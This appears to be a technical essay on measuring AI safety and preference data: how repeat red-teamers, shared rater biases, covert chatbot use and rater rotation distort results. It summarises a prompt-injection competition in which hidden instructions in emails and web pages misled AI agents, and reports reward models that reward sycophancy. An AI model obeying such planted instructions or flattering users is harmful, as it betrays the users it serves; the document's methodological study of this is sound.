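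Programmes with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues recommend focusing on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well. Their data don't prove that newcomers caused the extra discoveries, because software with more flaws may attract more researchers. Researchers also left old programmes when new ones opened, so the fall in discoveries within a programme partly reflects lost interest.

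A developer can estimate how much its red team has missed with a method that ecologists use to count species. *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing, gives the formula

S + Q₁² / (2Q₂)

as a lower bound on the total number of kinds. *STADS* (2018) is about automated tests, but a red team could use the formula by treating each attacker as one sample. S is then the number of kinds of failure found, Q₁ the number that exactly one attacker found, and Q₂ the number that exactly two found. If a team finds 30 kinds, of which 12 have one finder and 6 have two, the estimate is 30 + 144/12 = 42, so at least 12 kinds are probably still missing. It is important to count attackers and not attacks, because someone who repeats a rare attack 200 times would make it look common. The method can't detect failures that nobody in the pool would ever try.

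What a red-teaming competition finds can depend heavily on individual participants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent competition in which 464 people hid instructions in material such as emails and web pages to mislead AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The successful attacks included five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of the families each came entirely from one person, including the largest, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Without that person, the competition might have missed it. However, because the families are defined by similar wording, each is more likely to have a single author.

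The competition's success rates also look more precise than they are. The 50 busiest participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the competition had the equivalent of at most about 64 equally busy attackers. For agents using tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts, but at ρ = 0.01 the entire competition would be equivalent to at most 6,400 independent attempts.

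### When the attackers and the model both change

Reusing attackers makes it hard to tell whether a new model is safer than the last one. Suppose a new model halves every attacker's success rate, and six months of practice raises it by half:

| Attackers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpractised | 20% | 10% |
| Practised | 30% | 15% |

If a company tests the old model with beginners in January and the new one with the same people, now practised, in July, the attack success rate falls from 20% to 15%, and the company underestimates the improvement. If it tests the old model with a practised team and the new one with beginners, the rate falls from 30% to 10%, and the company overestimates the improvement. Only a comparison within one row, where the attackers are equally experienced, shows that the rate has halved.

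Dziemian and colleagues' competition had a small version of this problem. GPT-5.1 joined at the start of the second main wave, so its attack success rate comes entirely from that wave, while the other models' rates combine both. Attackers may have learned from the first wave, so comparing all the models on second-wave attempts alone would be fairer. Practice doesn't seem to have had much effect overall, since successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate. But some models began to fail more often after several thousand attempts, perhaps because attackers had found a strategy and reused it.

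The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a much larger change. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a way around one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a system released six months later. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The institute doesn't state in its section on safeguards whether the same people attacked both systems. Practice should have made the second attack faster, so it can't explain the increase, but differences between the experts could have affected the size of the increase. The first attack also used a publicly known weakness, and finding one is partly luck. Expert time is also not a constant measure of how strong safeguards are, because attackers and defenders evolve together,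 as Xander Davies, who works at the institute, emphasises in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

### Testing old and new models together

The remedy is to have returning and new attackers test both models during the same period. The developer hides which model is which, gives everyone the same time on each, and randomly chooses which model each person attacks first. It then compares each attacker's results on the two models, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. The developer has to keep the old model running with its original safeguards, because stored answers don't show how it would respond to a new attack.

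If the new model resists returning attackers but not newcomers, the developer has probably fixed the attacks it knew about without making the model much safer in general. If returning attackers succeed more often than newcomers, that doesn't prove that practice helped, because the less successful attackers may have left.

Randomizing the order of the models does not completely stop attackers from carrying discoveries from one model to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, those that had beaten the most resistant model worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten one of the weaker models never worked on the most resistant one. If the new model is more resistant than the old one, people who attack it first will bring better attacks to the old model than the others bring to the new one, which exaggerates the improvement. The developer can check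 for this by comparing only the results from the first model each person attacked, though this needs more people.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) comes close to this design. In its exercise, 127 paid red-teamers attacked the original GPT-5-Mini, a version of it trained to resist attacks, and the trained version with a monitor checking its output. Each person received ten combinations of a system and a type of task. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original, 11.7% against the trained version and 7.1% with the monitor. Because all three systems were tested in one exercise, months of extra practice can't explain the large first drop. The evidence that the monitor helped is weaker. The further drop of 4.6 points is only 1.8 standard errors even if all the roughly 530 tasks were independent, and they weren't, because each person attempted several.

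Developers can also compare models using an automated attacker, which they can freeze between tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one whose attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. But a model trained against a particular attacker may look safer against that attacker than against others. Automation can also narrow the range of attacks tested. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that researchers have found less varied attacks from attackers trained alongside the model they attack.

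### Who takes part now

Developers and public bodies recruit outside red-teamers through standing lists, open applications and public competitions. OpenAI (2023) invited experts to join a network that it could call on repeatedly. For its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI planned to invite trusted red-teamers from a vetted list and consider new applicants. The main prize was $25,000 for the first attack to get answers to all five test questions, which rewards one powerful attack more than a wide range of different ones.

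Many developers test their models with the same crowd through Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions. Its competition for attacks on AI agents, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on the same site, which had cash prizes and live leaderboards that give successful attackers a reason to return. If they do, results for different companies' models, and for successive models from one company, partly depend on the same people.

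Other exercises recruit more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an American pilot in late 2024 that was open to all residents and enrolled 457 people, and a Singaporean challenge that covered nine countries and languages. Open recruitment brings in people with different knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that they are new to red-teaming or that they share the work evenly.

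None of these sources appears to report how many participants had attacked models in the organisers' earlier exercises. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a defence developed by Anthropic, comes closest. It reports inviting 405 people, most of whom had previous experience, and asking applicants whether they were beginners, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters. Self-reported experience is a rough measure, and it doesn't show whether someone had attacked an earlier version of the same system. Dziemian and colleagues give the number of unique participants in one competition but not the number who came back. If participants keep the same Gray Swan accounts between rounds, Gray Swan could count returning attackers and publish separate success rates for them and for newcomers.

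## Errors that raters share, which more labels do not average out

Hiring more raters reduces the effect of any one rater's habits on the average label, but it doesn't remove the effect of a habit that all the raters share because they read the same instructions or consulted the same chatbot.

Suppose the public likes models A and B equally, but something in a company's labelling process makes every rater 3 percentage points more likely to choose A. With 1,000 otherwise independent judgments, A wins about 53% of comparisons and the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.1 points, which includes the correct 50%. With 100,000 judgments, the interval shrinks to ±0.3 points and excludes 50%.

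A shared influence can also make judgments correlate without shifting them all in the same direction. If a company uses five vendors, each with its own bias, raters from the same vendor will resemble each other, but the biases may partly cancel across vendors. Clustering standard errors by vendor would show the extra uncertainty. But if all five vendors use the same guide and it favours A, the guide's bias affects every judgment. No standard error calculated from those judgments can reveal this bias, because there is no unaffected group for comparison.

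### The arithmetic of a common shift

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this distinction to raters who work under sustained psychological strain. They suggest that such raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters, and their numbers are illustrative.

Let p₀ be the probability that an unaffected rater prefers a given answer, f the fraction of judgments that strain affects, and δ the change in probability for those judgments. The average preference is then

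(1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

In the earlier example, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, so the shift fδ is 3 points whatever the correlation ρ. Changes in raters' states don't average out if most of them push judgments in the same direction, even when each rater is affected independently.

Correlation between raters separately reduces the effective number of raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters who give one judgment each and work in groups of 200, for example at five vendors. If the correlation ρ between raters in the same group is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Hiring more people at the same five vendors could never raise the effective number above 50. Spreading the same 1,000 people over 50 vendors would raise it to about 345, but would leave the 3-point shift unchanged if strain were equally common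 at every vendor.

The assumed ρ of 0.1 is probably high for a simple comparison of two models. If A wins half of all comparisons, ρ = 0.1 implies that its win rate varies between vendors with a standard deviation of about 16 points. A company would probably notice if one vendor's raters chose A 34% of the time and another's chose it 66% of the time. At ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 5 points, and the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 334 independent raters. A company can estimate ρ by giving several vendors the same items.

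### How training can enlarge the shift

To fit raters' choices, a reward model needs a gap Δ between two answers' scores that matches the probability p of preferring one of them:

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If raters choose one answer 53% of the time instead of 50%, Δ rises from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is λ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have changed. A small λ lets the chatbot move further. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to

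starting probability × exp(reward / λ).

A change of 0.12 in the reward gap therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by exp(0.12/λ). The figures in the table are for two answers that would have been equally likely without the shift.

| λ | Odds multiplied by | Favoured answer's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

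This calculation assumes that the reward model fits the pair of answers exactly, that training reaches the ideal solution, and that the starting model and λ are the same with and without the shift. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once and fits each only approximately, and later rounds of training with other raters may dilute the effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the size of the effect in real systems is unknown.

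A small λ also magnifies genuine preferences. If unaffected raters prefer an answer 60% of the time, λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives it by about 58. A 3-point shift against that answer, to 57%, reduces the multiplier to about 17, so the chatbot would still usually give the better answer. The shift matters most when people like two answers about equally, as they might with two tones of voice.

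There is evidence that reward models pick up stylistic habits, but not that strain causes those habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of answers built to isolate particular features of style. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and the paper links such errors to the same features in the training data.

A developer who tests the reward model on judgments from the same strained workforce will miss the shift, even with a rater-disjoint split.

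### Guidelines and vendor feedback

Written instructions are often meant to shift all raters' judgments in the same direction. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts for OpenAI. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or agree with them). This shared shift is intended if OpenAI wants raters to apply its policy, but it would be an error if OpenAI used the ratings to estimate how much the public likes ChatGPT's answers.

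Task design can also change raters' labels unintentionally, as Kern and colleagues showed in a randomised experiment on hate speech labelling. Adding raters to one version of their task would only have made the estimate of that version's average more precise. A developer can test its guidelines the same way, by randomly giving each rater one of two wordings.

Evidence about vendor feedback is much weaker. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some contractors on OpenAI's projects review others' work, and that workers ask each other for advice in Slack channels. Either arrangement could spread one person's standards to many raters, but the report doesn't show that it did. A developer could test for vendor effects, such as the suspected one in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by randomly dividing one set of questions between vendors.

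### Distressing content

Most of the evidence that labelling causes psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. They describe two ways strain could affect preference data. Workers might carry it over from safety labelling, in which case their preferences should depend on their earlier assignments. Or the preference task might include prompts about abuse or self-harm, in which case a rater's judgments should change as they see more of these prompts.

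They note that public sources rarely show whether the same people do both kinds of work. Anthropic's early projects are an exception, because the company invited red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task. Nobody appears to have tested whether those workers' later choices differed from other people's.

The direction of any effect is also uncertain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw on psychological theories that people use their feelings as information and seek closeness when distressed, which would make comforting answers more attractive. But an exhausted rater might lose patience with effusive sympathy, which would make δ negative.

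Only one of their five predictions directly concerns raters: the preference for unconditional validation should grow with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires company records. The other four concern chatbots' answers. For example, when users write about grief or loneliness, an affected chatbot should comfort them at length before offering practical help, but it should behave normally when they ask for facts.

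If chatbots are warmest towards grieving users, that would be weak evidence of strain among raters, because a rating guide that asks for "appropriately" warm answers should produce the same pattern even if every rater is rested and content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk compare their hypothesis with a rival in which developers make chatbots about equally warmer on every subject. They also recognise deliberate design as an alternative explanation and say that only data on raters or controlled experiments could establish the cause.

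The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each prompt from each model. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than human raters, judged the new comparisons used in Tülu's preference training. The pilot can therefore test whether the measurements work and whether preference training increases the predicted pattern, but it can't show that strained human raters caused the pattern.

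A company could test the hypothesis more directly by randomly varying how much distressing material raters see before they judge a common set of answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that experiments that induce stress would need ethical review. Existing records could also be evidence against the hypothesis if they show that raters' choices stay stable over time after the company accounts for changes in prompts, models and guidelines.

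### Raters who follow a model's suggestions

Apart from task design, AI assistance has the strongest experimental evidence of these sources of a common shift. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied 410 crowdworkers who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and five people tagged each one. Some crowdworkers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's tags as plain text, as text labelled as AI-generated, or already highlighted on the screen.

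| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's tags that all five people applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's tags | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

GPT-4's tags were the same in both comparisons, so its score rose only because the human tags changed. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. The majority found people basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts without suggestions, and in 19 when the suggestions appeared as plain text.

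The usual warning signs would not have revealed this. Raters who saw suggestions felt more confident and did not fail the comprehension checks significantly more often. They also took longer, perhaps because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality. A team monitoring agreement would probably have concluded that its data had improved.

Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows that five people who review the same suggestion do not check it independently. The suggestions may still have improved the labels in some respects. The task was difficult and subjective, and there were no expert answers to show whether GPT-4 or the unassisted crowd was right. Suggestions might also have less influence on experts than on crowdworkers, or on raters who choose between two answers rather than among 20 tags.

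The problem also occurs in objective tasks. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people checked emissions figures that an AI had supplied, such as 523 where the table gave 533. Eckman and colleagues warn that people who are shown an answer in advance can be too ready to accept it.

### Covert use of AI

Raters may also consult a model without telling anyone. Two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox said people had lost work for this, and one of them said it happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of them, said its contracts prohibit the practice and it removes anyone it catches. We know from these accounts that some raters do it, but not how many.

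Surveys give a rough idea of how common AI use is among crowdworkers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated text. The paper cites another study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Both figures concern written answers. Raters who only click on the better of two replies have less to gain from a chatbot, but they also leave no text that could reveal its use, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that detection isn't reliable even with text.

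*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes people who let a model shape part of their answer from those who delegate the whole task. Estimates of full automation vary widely. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They detected automated responses at rates of 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less elsewhere. Most of these responses appeared to come from older scripted bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors, and has not let outside researchers examine the detection tool.

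*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found much higher rates. Across seven platforms, 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests. Both concern survey respondents, so neither gives a rate for preference raters working through vendors.

AI-assisted raters could shift the average even if they are a minority. Suppose ordinary raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time and a popular chatbot does so 80% of the time. If 20% of judgments copy the chatbot, the overall rate rises to 60%. Clustering by rater would not correct this, because the people who copied the chatbot have different identifiers, so they appear independent.

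Careless or hostile raters have a different effect. One worker told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Random choices pull every measured preference towards 50%, which weakens the data but doesn't favour any style of answer.

### Replacing the pool with a model judge

A developer could avoid covert AI use by openly asking a model to judge the answers. A model doesn't get tired and can rate the same item many times, but its repeated ratings are far from independent.

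Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, and each rated every item ten times under each of three prompts. On the main set, where half the answers were correct, the correlation between a model's repeated ratings of an item was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

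Here, a cluster is one model's ratings of one item, so ρ measures something different from a human rater's consistency across items. Rating new items still adds information, but rating the same item again soon stops helping. For the most consistent model under the standard prompt, going from ten to twenty ratings of an item raised the effective number of ratings only from 1.116 to 1.123, and no number of further ratings could raise it above 1.13.

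A majority vote doesn't remove errors that the ratings share. In Zhang and Martinez's simulations, a single rating was correct for about 86% of items. Taking the majority of ten ratings raised this to 99.6% when the ratings were independent, but made almost no difference when they were correlated at ρ = 0.90. Asking one person the same question ten times would probably help just as little, so the fair comparison is between ten different people and several different models.

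Different models may share errors too. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, Llama's tags matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's tags matched the unassisted crowd's (0.44 and 0.47). Both models may have been right on some excerpts, but we can't tell that from their agreement.

Clear instructions don't necessarily remove a model's bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had Gemma, one of Google's open models, judge answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model fitted to Gemma's preferences rewarded it. The researchers could see this because their reward model gives each named behaviour its own weight. They could prevent it by requiring that undesirable behaviours have no positive weight, but that works only for biases the developer has named. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a judge can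 pass on habits from its own training, so a shift that began with human raters could spread to models that no human rater helped to train.

Combining people and models may work better than using either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found strong biases in different models' preference labels. The models' labels agreed best with the original human labels when people guided the model and it could use retrieved examples. But this comparison can't reveal a bias that the human labels already had.

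A small set of trusted labels can correct an average more easily than it can correct individual judgments. Zhang and Martinez revealed the right answer for 10% of items. In the settings where the model accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They chose the labelled items to match the overall balance of correct and incorrect answers, so a random sample would probably help less. They got no better at telling which of the other items were correct.

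Preference data has no answer key, so the trusted labels have to come from other people. To reveal a shift that the original raters share, this second group must not have been exposed to its suspected cause. If the developer suspects its guidelines, the second group needs different instructions, and if it suspects covert AI use, the group needs to work where they can't consult a chatbot.

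## Rotating, capping and refreshing a rater pool

A developer can check its raters against an unexposed group only if it has kept some people back. It therefore has to decide who will rate what, and for how long, before it collects the judgments. The main policies solve different problems:

| Policy | Dependence | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each rater's judgments | Falls, because more people share the work | Falls only if the cap covers the rater's whole time on the project |
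| Rest periods | Unchanged | Fatigue and fresh memories fade, but learned facts and tricks remain |
| Replacing part of the pool each round | Falls across rounds, but not within one | Falls if the replacements are new to the work |
| Separate raters for training and test data | Unchanged within each dataset, but no rater links the two | Unchanged |
| Reserve of fresh raters | Unchanged in the main pool's data | Measurable, by comparing the reserve with the main pool |

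### Why rotation and caps need each other

Suppose a company needs 12,000 judgments a month for a year, shared equally among that month's raters, and the correlation ρ between one rater's judgments is 0.05. It could staff the work in several ways:

| Staffing | People hired in the year | Effective judgments in one month | Effective judgments in the year | Most judgments from one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
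| 20 raters, all replaced monthly | 240 | 390 | 4,650 | 600 |
| 400 raters, none replaced | 400 | 4,900 | 7,600 | 360 |
| 400 raters, a third replaced monthly | about 1,870 | 4,900 | 28,100 | 90 |
| 400 raters, all replaced monthly | 4,800 | 4,900 | 58,800 | 30 |

The first row shows rotation without a cap. No rater stays longer than a month, but each month's data carry only as much information as about 390 independent judgments. Replacing raters on a schedule also doesn't limit practice very well, since someone who gives 600 judgments in four weeks gets more practice than someone who gives 30 a month all year.

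The second row has a monthly cap of 30 but no rotation. Each month's data are much better, but by December every rater has already given 330 judgments, and there are no newcomers to compare them with. The year's total is also close to its ceiling of 8,000 (400/0.05), so another year with the same people would add almost nothing.

Replacing every rater every month solves both problems but is expensive. If recruiting and training a rater costs $40, the company would spend $192,000 on new raters, more than the $144,000 it would pay for the judgments at $1 each. Replacing a third of the raters each month would cost about $75,000, and no rater would make more than 90 judgments.

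A cap can also limit each person's share of the data. If nobody supplies more than a share s of the judgments, the effective number of raters is at least 1/s. A 1% cap therefore guarantees at least 100 effective raters, however unevenly people divide the work within that limit.

### The best workload for a fixed budget

Let c_r be the cost of recruiting and training a rater, and c_j the cost of one judgment. If R raters give m judgments each, they cost

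C = R(c_r + m·c_j).

The variance of the average judgment is proportional to (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/(Rm). Replacing R with C/(c_r + m·c_j) and multiplying out leaves only two terms that depend on m:

m·c_j·ρ + c_r(1 − ρ)/m.

The first term grows with m because the company is paying for more judgments that resemble each other. The second shrinks because each recruitment fee covers more judgments. Their product is the same for every m, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

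m = √[(c_r/c_j)(1 − ρ)/ρ].

With c_r = $40, c_j = $1 and ρ = 0.05, this gives √(40 × 19), or about 28 judgments per rater. A budget of $10,000 would then go furthest as follows:

| Judgments per rater | Raters | Total judgments | Effective judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1,380 |
| 28 | 147 | 4,116 | 1,750 |
| 50 | 111 | 5,550 | 1,610 |
| 100 | 71 | 7,100 | 1,190 |
| 600 | 15 | 9,000 | 290 |

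The best workload falls as ρ rises, from about 63 judgments per rater at ρ = 0.01 to 19 at ρ = 0.1 and 13 at ρ = 0.2. Nobody has published ρ for a company's preference data, but a wrong guess does little harm. A company that plans for ρ = 0.05 and asks each rater for 28 judgments loses about 14% of the achievable effective sample size if ρ is really 0.01, and about 11% if it is 0.2.

The formula is standard in survey and trial design. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter provide an R function that calculates the optimum from the cost of a cluster, the cost of an element and the similarity within clusters. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies the formula to medical measurements, with a cost of 60 per patient and 10 per measurement. The optimum is 3.74 measurements per patient, which implies a correlation of 0.3. The study would cost 12,180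 in total with one measurement per patient, 8,640 with three, 8,400 with four and 8,580 with five.

For a pool that already exists, c_r should include only the cost of bringing a rater back. If that cost is $2, the best workload for a new, separate study falls to about six judgments per rater, so the company should spread the work over as many of its trained raters as it can.

The formula treats a rater's tenth and six-hundredth judgments as equally good, so it leaves out both conditioning and skill. With 1,750 effective judgments, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.2 percentage points, which is smaller than a 2-point shift caused by practice. If raters need 20 paid practice judgments before their work is usable, the company can add $20 to c_r, which raises the optimum to about 34 judgments per rater. But the formula has no term for skill that keeps growing over months,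 or for whether people would want a job that ends after 28 judgments.

### What official surveys gain from rotation

The US Current Population Survey, which produces the country's unemployment rate, has used the same rotation scheme since July 1953. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey*, each monthly sample consists of eight groups of addresses. A group takes part for four months, leaves for eight, and returns for another four. Three quarters of the sample is therefore the same from one month to the next, and half is the same as a year earlier. The bureau says the overlap improves estimates of change and the limit on interviews avoids overburdening households.

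Overlap makes estimates of change more precise because people's lasting differences partly cancel. Let V be the variance of one month's estimate, k the share of the sample that overlaps, and r the correlation between a household's answers in the two months. The variance of the change is 2V(1 − kr). At k = 0.75 and an assumed r = 0.6, that is 1.1V, compared with 2V for two separate samples. The variance of the two months' average is (V/2)(1 + kr), or 0.725V, compared with 0.5V for separate samples, so overlap makes this estimate less precise. Likewise, a developer should keep some raters if it wants to know whether its chatbot improved, and replace them if it wants to know what people like in general.

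A precise estimate of change can still be wrong if the returning people have changed. The Current Population Survey has a known problem of this kind, called rotation bias. Each group represents the whole population, so its position in the schedule should not affect the answers. But *Measuring labor force participation* reports that an average of 65.8% of people in their first month were working or looking for work, compared with 64.2% of those in their eighth. Following a fixed group over time would therefore show more people apparently leaving unemployment than entering it. The gap could come from conditioning, attrition or both.

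The survey limits the damage by keeping the mix of respondents' experience constant. Every month, an eighth of the sample is new, an eighth is on its second interview, and so on. If the bias at each stage stays the same, it affects the level of the unemployment rate but largely cancels when analysts compare two months. A rater pool that begins with newcomers and replaces a third each round doesn't reach a constant mix until the third round, so its first comparisons are the least reliable.

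The same schedule helps the bureau change its sample gradually. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey*, households from a new sample were due to enter one rotation group at a time between April 2025 and July 2026. A developer could likewise switch vendors one group of raters at a time and have both vendors' raters judge the same items during the transition.

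Groups that join at different times can differ for reasons other than experience. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's *More than missing data* (2026) covers the four survey months after the 2025 US government shutdown. Response rates followed different patterns in households that had entered the survey before the shutdown and those that entered after it. A developer could see a similar difference between raters recruited before a pay cut and those recruited after it.

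Some panels add new people without making anyone leave. *Health in Germany* describes a German health panel that plans to add a new group every two years, partly because births, deaths and migration change the population. The panel also tries to keep its long-term members, because they repay the cost of recruiting them. Adding new people provides a comparison group but does not limit how experienced the older members become.

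### Fresh ears and trained ears

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that sets technical standards, has rules for judging sound quality that differ sharply on who may serve as a listener. ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), still in force, covers telephone speech. Researchers commonly cite it for the rule that listeners should not have taken part in any subjective test in the previous six months, or in a listening test in the previous year. Such a rule suits a test meant to predict how ordinary callers will react.

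Online studies have to rely on self-reports to apply a rule like this. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) asked participants when they last took an audio listening test and how tired they were. It also admitted only people who had completed at least 100 tasks on the platform with a success rate above 97%. The second requirement works against the first because it selects people who do a lot of online work.

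ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) calls for only expert listeners when the defects in sound are very small. It states that experts matter more as the systems under test get better, and that training can turn some initially weak listeners into experts. It also says the results are not mainly meant to describe the general public. Trainees are advised to meet in groups of about three and discuss the defects they hear. These discussions may make them better listeners, but they also give them a shared standard.

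The same document limits sessions to 20–30 minutes, usually 10 to 15 trials, with a rest at least as long as the session. The stated reason is fatigue. A half-hour break won't make an expert hear like a newcomer again, and even eight months away probably wouldn't.

In support of using experts, ITU (2019) argues that people exposed to a defect for long enough may learn to hear it, so experts' verdicts today may predict the public's later. By the same reasoning, a rater who has grown tired of a phrase the chatbot often repeats may predict how daily users will feel about it in six months. When there is doubt, ITU advises investigating how expert and non-expert opinions relate, which a developer can do by having both groups rate the same answers.

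Caps are also looser than the workload formula might suggest. In *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity* (2020), crowdworkers could complete up to ten tasks of ten speech samples each. ITU's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018) allows two designs. In one, each worker does a single task from a carefully balanced set. In the other, workers do several tasks, the analyst uses a mixed model, and anyone who rates at least half of the dataset ideally earns a bonus. The bonus makes sense for comparing systems, because a listener's general leniency largely cancels when that listener rates much of the dataset.

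*P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) repeated the training in its speech tests at fixed intervals to keep participants' standards from drifting. A developer could do the same with raters, but if the training examples favour one style, repeating them will spread that preference to all the raters.

### Keeping a reserve that is really fresh

Platforms already have tools to exclude earlier participants. Prolific's *How can I prevent specific participants from accessing my study?* explains that clients can exclude everyone who took part in selected earlier studies, or upload a blocklist of participant IDs, which is useful for a client with several accounts. Prolific's *How can I invite specific participants to my study?* describes an allowlist for bringing back the same people.

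These lists can keep training and test raters apart and hold a returning group together, but they contain only what the client knows about each rater. Someone who has never worked for this client may have compared chatbot answers for another vendor all year. *New prescreening filter* (Damer, 2016) announced a Prolific filter that partly addresses this by admitting people according to how many studies they have completed, for example fewer than ten. The filter was a response to evidence that non-naive participants can weaken experimental effects. It counts studies of every kind, so it can't separate people who have completed 200 diet surveys from people who have rated 200 chatbots.

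The best reserve is a random part of the original recruits. If a developer hires 500 people in March and randomly chooses 100 to wait until June, the two groups differ at the start only by chance. People hired in June may differ because the pay, the vendor or the time of year has changed. The developer should pay the waiting group a retainer, since some will otherwise leave, and ask them about any work for other clients. A panel that starts without a comparison group, such as the one in *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, can't create one later.

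### Old and new raters on the same anchor items

Most developers will have to make do with newcomers recruited later. Suppose a company starts in March with 300 new raters who score a chatbot's answers from 0 to 100. In June, it drops 100 of them at random and invites the other 200 back, but only 160 return. It also hires 100 newcomers through the same channel. In both rounds, every rater scores 20 stored answers, called anchor items, hidden among the new ones. The company has two matched sets of anchor items and gives returning raters the set they haven't seen, so nobody can repeat a score from memory.

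| Group | Average anchor score in March | Average anchor score in June |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 original raters | 60 | – |
| The 160 who returned | 62 | 55 |
| The 100 newcomers | – | 59 |

In June, the returning raters score the anchors 4 points lower than the newcomers do. This difference combines the effect of experience, the effect of attrition, and any difference between the people hired in March and in June. The March scores reveal part of the attrition, because the people who later returned were already 2 points more generous than the original pool. Comparing the changes removes that head start:

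(55 − 62) − (59 − 60) = −6.

The returning raters became 7 points stricter, while new raters in June were 1 point stricter than new raters in March. Experience therefore accounts for about 6 of the 7 points, and attrition hid a third of that effect.

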